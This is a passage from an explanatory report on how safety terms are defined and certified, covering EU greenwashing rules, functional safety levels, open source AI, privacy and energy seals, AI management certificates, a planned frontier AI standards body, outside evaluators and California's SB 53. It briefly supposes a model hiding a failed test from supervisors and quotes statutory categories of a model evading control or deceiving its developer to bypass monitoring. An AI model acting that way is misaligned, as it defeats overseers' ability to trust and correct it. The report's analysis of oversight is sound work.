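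The directive also bans sustainability labels unless a public authority created them or they are based on a certification scheme. Such a scheme must publish its requirements, be open to every seller that meets them and be able to withdraw the label. A third party independent of both the seller and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, reports that OEKO-TEX, which runs textile labels, prepared for the directive by setting up a separate verification arm.

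These conditions cover who does the checking but not how strict the standard must be. According to the European Commission, each scheme sets its own requirements after consulting experts and interested groups. An honest and independent scheme could therefore certify companies against a very easy standard.

The ban on generic claims should spare authorities some of the slow and disputed judgements that the Commission's 2020 review required. Under the general rule against misleading claims, an authority had to show that a claim was likely to affect what an average consumer bought. For a banned generic claim, it needs to show only that the claim is generic and that the seller lacks the required proof.

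There will still be disputes over which claims are generic. A company name that includes "green" may or may not suggest an environmental benefit, depending on the context. Bird & Bird's *Directive to empower consumers for the green transition* predicts that it will take several court decisions to settle how much explanation makes a claim specific. The EU directive covers only what businesses tell consumers, although Clancy notes that some countries, including Germany, scrutinise claims between businesses too.

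If authorities enforce the ban, "green" will have a checkable meaning that varies by product. On a mattress, for example, it could mean that the product meets the Ecolabel's criteria for mattresses. A shopper wouldn't know the details but could find out what the seller had to prove. Nobody can yet say whether this will reduce pollution, and the Commission must report by September 2031 on how the directive is working. Some companies may respond by saying less about the environment. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this response from trusted firms when exaggeration is punished.

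### Early enforcement and the missing second law

National authorities enforce the directive, but on 28 September 2026 the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* said that too many countries were late in writing it into national law.

Austria's version of the ban gives sellers another three years to market goods they have already produced as environmentally friendly. Greenpeace's *EmpCo* (2026) announced a complaint to the European Commission about this, made jointly with another Austrian group. The Commission's guidance supports the complaint, since it says old stock must comply from the first day and suggests covering banned claims with stickers. But the guidance isn't binding, and it lets authorities consider whether a seller has made reasonable efforts.

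In Germany, Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing* says the group will continue its spot checks of companies and take legal action over breaches. According to Clancy, a company that breaks the rules could be fined 4 per cent of its revenue in the country concerned, and might have to withdraw the product or run advertisements admitting to greenwashing. The law is too new to have a record of such penalties.

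The European Union had planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, for specific claims such as "made with 30 per cent less water". The Commission proposed it in March 2023. Companies would generally have needed independent verification of a claim before using it. Member states' governments agreed their position in June 2024 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). A year later, when negotiations with the European Parliament were almost over, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, citing the burden on very small companies, and the final round of talks was cancelled. By August 2026 only half of the two-part plan had survived, according to *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026).

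Without the second law, the ban on generic claims gives companies a reason to replace vague wording with specific wording that nobody has to check in advance. Specific claims are easier to disprove, and a seller must still be able to produce evidence if an authority asks. But Atkinson found that specific claims also win more trust, so a company that replaces "eco-friendly" with an invented figure for water savings may mislead customers more effectively than before, until somebody asks for the evidence.

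## "Functional safety" and "open source" as definitions without a statute

Engineers and programmers have defined "functional safety" and "open source" without legislation. Both definitions are fairly exact, but "open source" has proved easier to apply too broadly, especially to AI models.

### From "unacceptable risk" to a number

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. In a guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety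 because it doesn't respond to an input.

IEC 61508 doesn't set a number for "unacceptable" risk, and without one the word is as vague as "safe". Each company's management decides how much risk to tolerate, as the 61508 Association, an industry group, explains in *The IEC61508 Senior Manager's hymn sheet* (2017). Britain's Chemical Industries Association, for example, recommends keeping each employee's risk of a fatal accident below 1 in 10,000 a year.

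Engineers then work out how reliable the protection must be and assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection in frequent or continuous use, each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. IEC (1997) gave these ranges in a draft of the standard's first edition, and Pilz's *IEC 62061* lists the same ranges for SIL 1 to SIL 3 in a related machinery standard.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure |
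|---|---:|---:|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

IEC's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover that the operator lifts for cleaning. The hazard analysis shows that the blade must stop within a second once the cover is 5 millimetres open. IEC gives this function SIL 2 but doesn't show the calculation.

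Suppose the operator spends 2,000 hours a year at the machine, every dangerous failure severs the operator's hand, and the company tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of that injury each year. The protection can then have at most 0.001 / 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, dangerous failures per hour, which is in the range for SIL 2. If the company tolerated a 1 in 100 chance, the limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁶, and SIL 1 would be enough.

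The standard therefore doesn't stop a company from accepting too much danger. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. IEC 61508 lets a factory owner do the same, but the owner has to choose a figure, which other people can challenge. British sites that could have a major chemical accident have already stated their figure in a safety report, and the 61508 Association tells them to use the same one when they work out their SILs.

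The precision also has limits. The IEC accepted that engineers can predict failure rates only for hardware, which breaks more or less at random. A software error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers working to a higher SIL must use stricter design and testing methods to guard against such errors, and somebody must judge whether those methods are strict enough.

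### Who holds suppliers to the level

IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer insists on it. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive regulates hazardous chemical sites. According to its *Discipline guidance*, a site must justify how often it tests its protective systems if it doesn't follow IEC 61508 or IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries. Customers can be stricter. *David Lewis discusses the value of adopting a new international standard* quotes one of the first British companies to gain certification, which said that more and more buyers were making compliance a condition of their contracts.

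A supplier can't redefine a SIL to suit its product, because the level applies to the whole protective system, from the sensor to the brake or valve. Suppose a sensor, a controller and a brake each have 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is within the range for SIL 3. If the failure of any one of them disables the protection, the rates add up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the system reaches only SIL 2. The 61508 Association says such results are not unusual. It also says that only the company using the equipment, not a salesperson, can claim a part is "proven in use", and that the company needs records from the same application to do so.

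Someone independent must also assess the work. In its 1997 draft, the IEC recommended at least an independent person for SIL 1 and an independent organisation for SIL 4, although a sufficiently separate part of the same company could qualify.

A high SIL is also less flattering than most labels. If a plant needs SIL 3 protection, the risk without it would be more than 1,000 times what the company tolerates. The owner has little reason to exaggerate the level the plant needs, and may be tempted to understate it to save money.

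Suppliers of parts have a reason to exaggerate, and some buyers let them. The 61508 Association complains that buyers ask for certificates for individual parts, which the standard doesn't require, and forget to ask about a requirement it does contain, that the supplier manage safety. Some go away "surprisingly happy with a certificate". The exact definition hasn't prevented this confusion, but a competent engineer can use it to show that a part certified for SIL 2 doesn't make a system SIL 2.

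### Machine learning, cars and chatbots

Standards bodies have been slow to extend functional safety to AI. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a joint report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC, notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. Engineers normally write a specification and test the software against it, but a machine learning system learns its behaviour from data. If the data lack an important case, the system may get that case wrong. If the system keeps learning in use, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested.

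A car's camera and computer may work perfectly while its software fails to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair, because few wheelchairs appeared in the training data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers shortcomings of this kind as well as faults. ISO considered the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, so it asks for an assurance argument for each project, much like a safety case. ISO/IEC is preparing a fuller series on AI and functional safety, but *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a draft in April 2026.

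Nobody can calculate a safety integrity level (SIL) for a general-purpose chatbot. The blade guard has one function, and people can agree whether it has failed. A chatbot may help one person with a recipe and the next with a drug dose, so the same size of error can be harmless or fatal. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf calls the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate because nobody has defined the conditions in which they are meant to operate. A developer could count dangerous answers per million conversations, but the rate would hold only for that mix of users. The failures also wouldn't be random, because someone who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards can keep using it.

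A narrower use is easier to assess. Suppose a hospital lets a chatbot set the dose on a drug pump, but puts a simple conventional device between them that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Engineers could give the device a safety integrity level (SIL). That level would apply only to the device, not to the chatbot, and the device would not protect against a wrong dose below the maximum.

### "Open source" without a trademark

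The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit founded by programmers in 1998, published the Open Source Definition that year. The definition requires a licence to let people read a program's source code, change it and pass it on. The licence also can't exclude any group of people or field of work, so a program that researchers may use but businesses may not isn't open source. OSI reviews licences and publishes a list of those that qualify.

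OSI tried to register "open source" as a trademark but gave up in 1999 because the phrase was too descriptive, so it can't use trademark law to stop a company from misusing the term. Other people have done much of the enforcement for ordinary software. In 2018 the database company MongoDB adopted a licence with heavy conditions for firms that sold its database as an online service. Debian and Red Hat, which distribute versions of the Linux operating system, stopped including the database, and MongoDB withdrew the licence from OSI's review in 2019.

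AI models don't fit the 1998 definition well, because their behaviour depends not only on source code but also on weights, the numbers set during training, which in turn depend on the training data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* points out that OSI was well placed to define the term for AI because it already maintained the original definition. OSI released the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after two years of work.

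### The dispute over training data

Under the 2024 definition, a developer must release the model's weights, the code used to train and run the model, and all the training data the developer can legally share. For the rest of the data, the Open Source Initiative asks for enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system from the same or similar data.

Critics wanted the definition to require the release of all training data. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called the missing requirement a gap that the field would eventually have to fill. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* summarises the critics' argument that anything less than full access compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. OSI replies that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models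 trained only on open data. All Things Open adds that European copyright law lets developers train on some material that they may not redistribute. Requiring publication would also exclude models trained on medical records.

If a hospital released the code and weights of a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, along with a good description of the records it was trained on, a second hospital could adapt the model or train a similar one on its own patients. But without the records themselves, it couldn't check whether they contained mistakes that made the model unreliable for children. The definition therefore protects the freedom to build on a model better than the ability to inspect it.

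The data rule is also harder to check than the 1998 conditions. A lawyer can read a software licence in an afternoon, but somebody might have to train another model to prove that a description of the data is good enough, which can cost millions of dollars. People could also disagree about whether the result was "substantially equivalent".

Others objected to having a single threshold. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that OSI should have helped define a spectrum of openness. But Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineers supported OSI, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*.

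### Restrictive licences and the European exemption

By the time OSI published its AI definition, Meta had been describing its Llama models as open source for more than a year. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, but the licence prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. Either restriction would disqualify ordinary software under the 1998 definition. OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* reported that Meta's models didn't meet the new definition either.

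Critics call it "openwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a developer presents a product as open although its licence or missing material prevents people from using, studying or changing it freely. A more accurate term is "open weight", which means that people can download a model's weights, whatever else the developer withholds. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author who works at Meta, uses "open" instead of "open source" to include such models.

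Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of open-source models can have fewer legal duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models and, if they are outside the Union, appoint a representative there. The Act exempts a model from these duties if it has a "free and open-source licence" and the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which include the most capable ones.

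In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) read "open-source" strictly in some respects and loosely in others:

| Feature of the release | Open source under OSI's 2024 definition? | Eligible for the exemption, according to the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for research only | No | No |
| Separate licence needed above a number of users | No | No |
| Ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety | No | Yes, if the ban is proportionate and objective |
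| Weights published, but not the training code | No | Yes, with information on architecture and use |
| Only a summary of the training content | No | Yes |

The Commission also considers a model ineligible if people can use it only on the developer's own website and must pay or see advertisements there. The developer may still sell optional support.

A model whose licence has a threshold like Llama's would therefore lose the exemption, while one that OSI rejects for keeping its training code secret could qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts may read the Act differently. The Act also doesn't regulate advertising, so a company that loses the exemption can still advertise its model as open source.

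### Why one meaning held better

The lack of a trademark on "open source" explains only part of the difference, because anyone can print "functional safety" on a box too. The more important reason is that someone with authority over the installation asks for evidence of functional safety. A chemical company that buys a weak protective system may kill its own workers and have to answer to HSE, so it has good reasons to check what the supplier means by SIL 2. Llama's licence requires a company with 700 million users to get permission, but that doesn't affect a small firm that downloads the model. Most users have no reason to object to the "open source" label, and those who do object can't withhold anything Meta needs.

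MongoDB's case was different because Debian and Red Hat had rules about licences and decided what went into their own products. "Open source" kept its meaning better where a distributor had to apply the definition before passing the software on.

Timing probably mattered as well. Standards bodies did not assign SILs to machine learning before they knew how to justify them, which kept the levels meaningful but left developers with little guidance for years. OSI could not control when companies began to use its term, and by 2024 it was asking a large company to drop a description the public already knew.

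This comparison rests on two cases, and nobody has counted how often people misuse either term. The complaints about certificates suggest that people misuse SILs more than the standard's text would lead one to expect. But a buyer who doubts a claim of SIL 2 can ask for the failure rates and add them up. It is harder to check whether a model is open source, because the seller, OSI and the European Commission may each use a different definition.

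## Certificates and seals, from privacy and energy labels to AI

Most buyers can't check a supplier's failure rates, so they rely on certification, a statement by a body other than the seller that a product, process or organisation meets a written standard. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Investigators have measured how good those checks were for two American seals, TRUSTe's for online privacy and the government's Energy Star for efficient appliances.

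### TRUSTe

TRUSTe began certifying websites in the late 1990s. A site that met its privacy rules and paid a fee could show its seal, and eBay put the seal on the page where new users registered. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such private schemes in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether certified sites were more trustworthy than others. He checked about half a million of the web's most popular sites against TRUSTe's membership list and data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived there. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman counted sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy.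 He repeated the comparison for a rival seal, BBBOnLine's.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to be untrustworthy.

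One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an address given to it received 485 emails a week. This may not have broken TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit email or software downloads. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures describe TRUSTe's effort, not how the sites behaved afterwards. But Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, measured what he thought users cared about rather than compliance with TRUSTe's standard. The seal could have correctly shown that a site met that standard and still have misled people who took it as a sign of an honest business.

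TRUSTe's standard was low. One rule repeated a federal law on unsubscribing from email, and another repeated the encryption that credit card networks already required. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites to assess themselves and on users to complain. It had reported revoking only two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

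TRUSTe also depended on fees of up to $7,999 a year from the sites it judged, so turning one away cost it money. The fees can't be the whole explanation, because BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000. But BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and admitted only members of a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory complaints record. Its sites did better in the study, although with only three failures the difference could be due to chance. Strictness also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had issued 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

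A seal with lax standards can benefit for years from the reputation of its first members. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe listed in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 it listed in January 2006 did. Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour. If sites don't change much, the figures show that TRUSTe admitted worse sites over time.

The FTC eventually took action over a narrower matter. TRUSTe's website said that it recertified every company each year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep calling it a nonprofit after it became for-profit in 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that the company admitted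 no wrongdoing. The final order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, with a penalty of up to $16,000 for each violation (FTC, 2015).

The FTC never had to decide whether any of the certified sites deserved trust, because "every year" was exact enough for TRUSTe to break.

### Energy Star

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star in 1992 to help people find efficient products, and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. The label generally requires a product to use 10 to 25 per cent less energy than the federal minimum standard allows. A laboratory can measure energy use, unlike trustworthiness. Until 2011, however, the agencies mostly accepted manufacturers' measurements without checking them.

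The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star's certification process for *Energy Star Program* (2010). Its investigators invented four manufacturers, with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

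One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its energy figures looked plausible, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description. Another was a "room air cleaner", which the invented manufacturer's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. Officials queried the figures for a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20 per cent more efficient than any certified rival, but accepted an email confirming them. Real companies then asked to buy products from two of the invented firms.

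Requiring outside testing helped only when somebody checked that the test had taken place. Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. The two products it rejected were a ventilating fan and a light bulb. Officials asked the designated testing body about the fan and learned that it had never been tested there, and the bulb lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner was also supposed to meet an outside laboratory's safety standard, but officials accepted the investigators' assurance that it did and never contacted the laboratory.

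GAO's test showed that a dishonest company could easily get the label. The result of 15 out of 20 doesn't measure how common fraud was, because GAO chose the products to probe the system and gave them figures that met the requirements. GAO also didn't test the checks on products already in shops.

In September 2009, six months before GAO published its results, the agencies had agreed to require tests in accredited laboratories. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), the new certification procedures took effect on 1 January 2011. They are still the basis of the programme, as ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification* explains. Before a manufacturer can use the label, a laboratory recognised by EPA must test the product and a recognised certification body must review the results.

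Certifiers also test products after they go on sale. EPA originally wanted these checks to cover at least 10 per cent of certified basic models. Under ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities*, EPA can nominate up to half of the products to be tested, and the certifier picks the rest at random. The certifier must report a failure to EPA within two business days. In 2023 certifiers tested more than 1,200 products and EPA disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94 per cent according to ENERGY STAR. That rate may not hold for all labelled products, since EPA may nominate those it already suspects, and there is no comparable figure from before 2011. The best evidence of improvement is that products must now be tested in a laboratory, which rules out imaginary ones like the alarm clock.

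After the reform, manufacturers still pay the certifiers and, with more than 20 to choose from, could pick a lenient one. But EPA writes the standard, decides who may certify, and learns of failures from the later tests. The Department of Agriculture supervises organic certifiers in much the same way. TRUSTe, by contrast, wrote its own rules, applied them, and decided whether to investigate its own clients.

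Some manufacturers told GAO they were thinking of certifying fewer products because testing under the new system was expensive. Many said they couldn't sell in some markets without the label, so a voluntary programme had become much like regulation, but without an independent review of EPA's decisions. Manufacturers that stayed out lost sales because federal agencies generally had to buy efficient products and many state rebates depended on the label. The arrangement may change again, since *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reports that the two agencies settled a plan for the programme's transition in September.

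### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI companies can already get a certificate that sounds like proof of responsible AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO doesn't certify anyone, so companies hire certification bodies to do the audits.

The auditor first reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. The company needs an AI policy, named people responsible for it, and procedures for assessing risks and its systems' effects on people. It must also audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and the information given to users, and the company must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a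 shorter audit each year.

None of this sets a limit on what a model may do. Suppose a company's procedure requires staff to test whether each new model gives useful help with nerve agents, and a manager to decide whether the risk is acceptable. One model gives such help in 12 of 100 attempts, and the manager accepts the risk under the company's criteria. An auditor who finds the test, the record and the signature may see no breach. But a company that skipped the required test could lose its certificate even if its model was harmless.

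A buyer still learns something from such a certificate. A company with no record of who approved a model, or why, will struggle to learn from its mistakes, and a hospital or bank that buys the model may want to see such records. But functional safety standards also set a target for the equipment itself, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such target for a model.

The companies mostly describe their certificates accurately in the text of their announcements, but more loosely in the headlines. When Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, it named the management system in the title and listed the services covered. Anthropic's announcement of January 2025 also explained that the certificate was for its management system, but the title was *Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI*. The title is defensible, since "responsible AI" describes a company's conduct,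 but someone who read only the title could easily think that an auditor had examined Claude and found it responsible.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A certificate for AI models would need a standard, and the leading developers have proposed to write one. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

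Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved itself, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

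OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The new body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

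The change removed the FINRA model's main means of enforcement. American law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, so a broker that refuses to cooperate may lose its business. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer that refused testing would eventually lose the American market. The companies had not said what would happen under the September plan to a developer that refused, or to a member that failed a test and released its model anyway.

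It was also unclear whether the authority would test anything itself. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and write the criteria for which models need evaluation. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they had already made, which could make vague promises easier to check. But the working group hadn't decided whether the authority would run tests or leave them to the government's testing centre, which some members thought lacked the resources. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, though their models could qualify later.

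The argument for letting companies do this is that they have the expertise and money, and can act sooner than the government. Most people who know how to test frontier models work in the industry, and large tests need a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that funding would need to come mostly from industry for these reasons. With the executive order stalled, waiting for the government could also mean having no common standard.

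A shared standard could also ease Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals, which it gave as a reason for loosening its scaling policy. If every leading developer had to meet the same test before release, none would fall behind the others by waiting until its protections were ready. This works only if the rivals that matter are members and can't leave without penalty. If an authority had only three members and no penalty for leaving, each company would have only some reassurance about the other two and would still have reason to worry about developers outside it.

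Critics worry that the companies would write rules that suit themselves, but they disagree about how. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which earned fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison implies that the tests would be too easy. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears barriers to competitors, and accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Both criticisms could be right. A standard could require months of expensive paperwork that a small developer can't afford, and still set a pass mark that every large developer already meets.

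Energy Star shows that industry money doesn't make a standard worthless, but manufacturers don't write the Energy Star standard. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a similar separation for AI, with different bodies to specify what "safe" and "tested" mean, build testing tools, and evaluate models. AI companies could pay for the tools, but not for writing the specifications. This would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but leave open who would provide the neutral funding. The article also says that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models.

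The biggest difference from Energy Star is that AI has no settled way to measure safety. EPA can buy a refrigerator, repeat the test and get a similar result. But an AI developer may change a model or its filters after certification, and users may get around safeguards that worked during the test. A seal marked only "safe" would be out of date almost immediately. A seal that listed the model version, the tests and the date would at least show what the evaluator had found, and it would be easier to withdraw if a later test gave a different result.

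Buyers might put some of the pressure on developers that the authority can't. If governments and banks bought only models that had passed its tests, developers would have a commercial reason to join, as appliance makers had with Energy Star. But a bad standard would then do more damage, because buyers might stop asking for their own tests.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

While the standards authority was still a plan, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outsiders examine their work. These assessors write reports rather than award a seal. Readers can see what the assessors found and how, but somebody has to read the reports and decide whether the findings are acceptable.

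Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, on 15 October 2026, that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

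OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding unexpected problems. Someone with an employee's access can follow a strange result from one team to another, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope may have no right to look further. OpenAI's arrangement uses several organisations with different methods, so a mistake by one is less likely to go unnoticed. But having several assessors doesn't help with a subject that all four scopes leave out.

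How much the right to redact matters depends on how the companies use it. Suppose METR finds that a model hid a failed test from its supervisors in 3 of 50 trials. Redacting the name of an unreleased product would not affect the finding, but redacting the number of trials would prevent readers from telling whether the fault was rare or common. An assessor can partly protect readers by marking each redaction and saying whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

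If an assessor finished that report two weeks before a release and agreed to delay publishing it for six weeks, customers would learn about the fault a month after they began using the model. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the assessor can refuse. But an assessor that needs continued access for its work has a reason to agree, even if nobody threatens to withdraw that access.

The comparison with bank examiners is accurate about access but not about authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't make the examiner leave. METR is in Anthropic's offices by agreement with Anthropic, and its main power is to publish what it finds. This can tell people more than they could learn about a website certified by TRUSTe, but it falls short of the rule Miranda Bogen said is needed to make companies fix what testers find.

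METR also has a place in both companies' schemes. According to 李, its founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to the planned standards authority, though some people on the list had not yet been approached. Few organisations have METR's experience, so it is a natural choice for each role. But if the same small group helped to write the tests and then applied them inside the leading companies, outsiders would have few independent experts left to tell them whether the tests were any good.

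## Safety terms defined in AI statutes

Unlike the outside assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to, statutes bind developers without their consent. California, New York and Illinois have passed closely matching laws on frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act covers the same kind of model. New York and Illinois put "safety" in the titles of their laws, but none of the three states defines the word. They define narrower terms, such as "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", and attach duties to those.

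### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a stage in which the developer rewards the model for good results.

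A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
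- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

These conditions exclude many harms that other people call AI safety problems. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over a year, the deaths wouldn't count because they wouldn't come from a single incident. Unfair loan decisions don't count either. The definition apparently also excludes an attack in which a criminal gang uses a model to shut down a power grid and kills 60 people, if the gang directs the attack itself, because expert-level help counts only for the listed weapons. California's definition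 is therefore closer to the concerns of the existential-risk community than to the engineers' idea of safety, though its threshold of 51 deaths is far short of extinction.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
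- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

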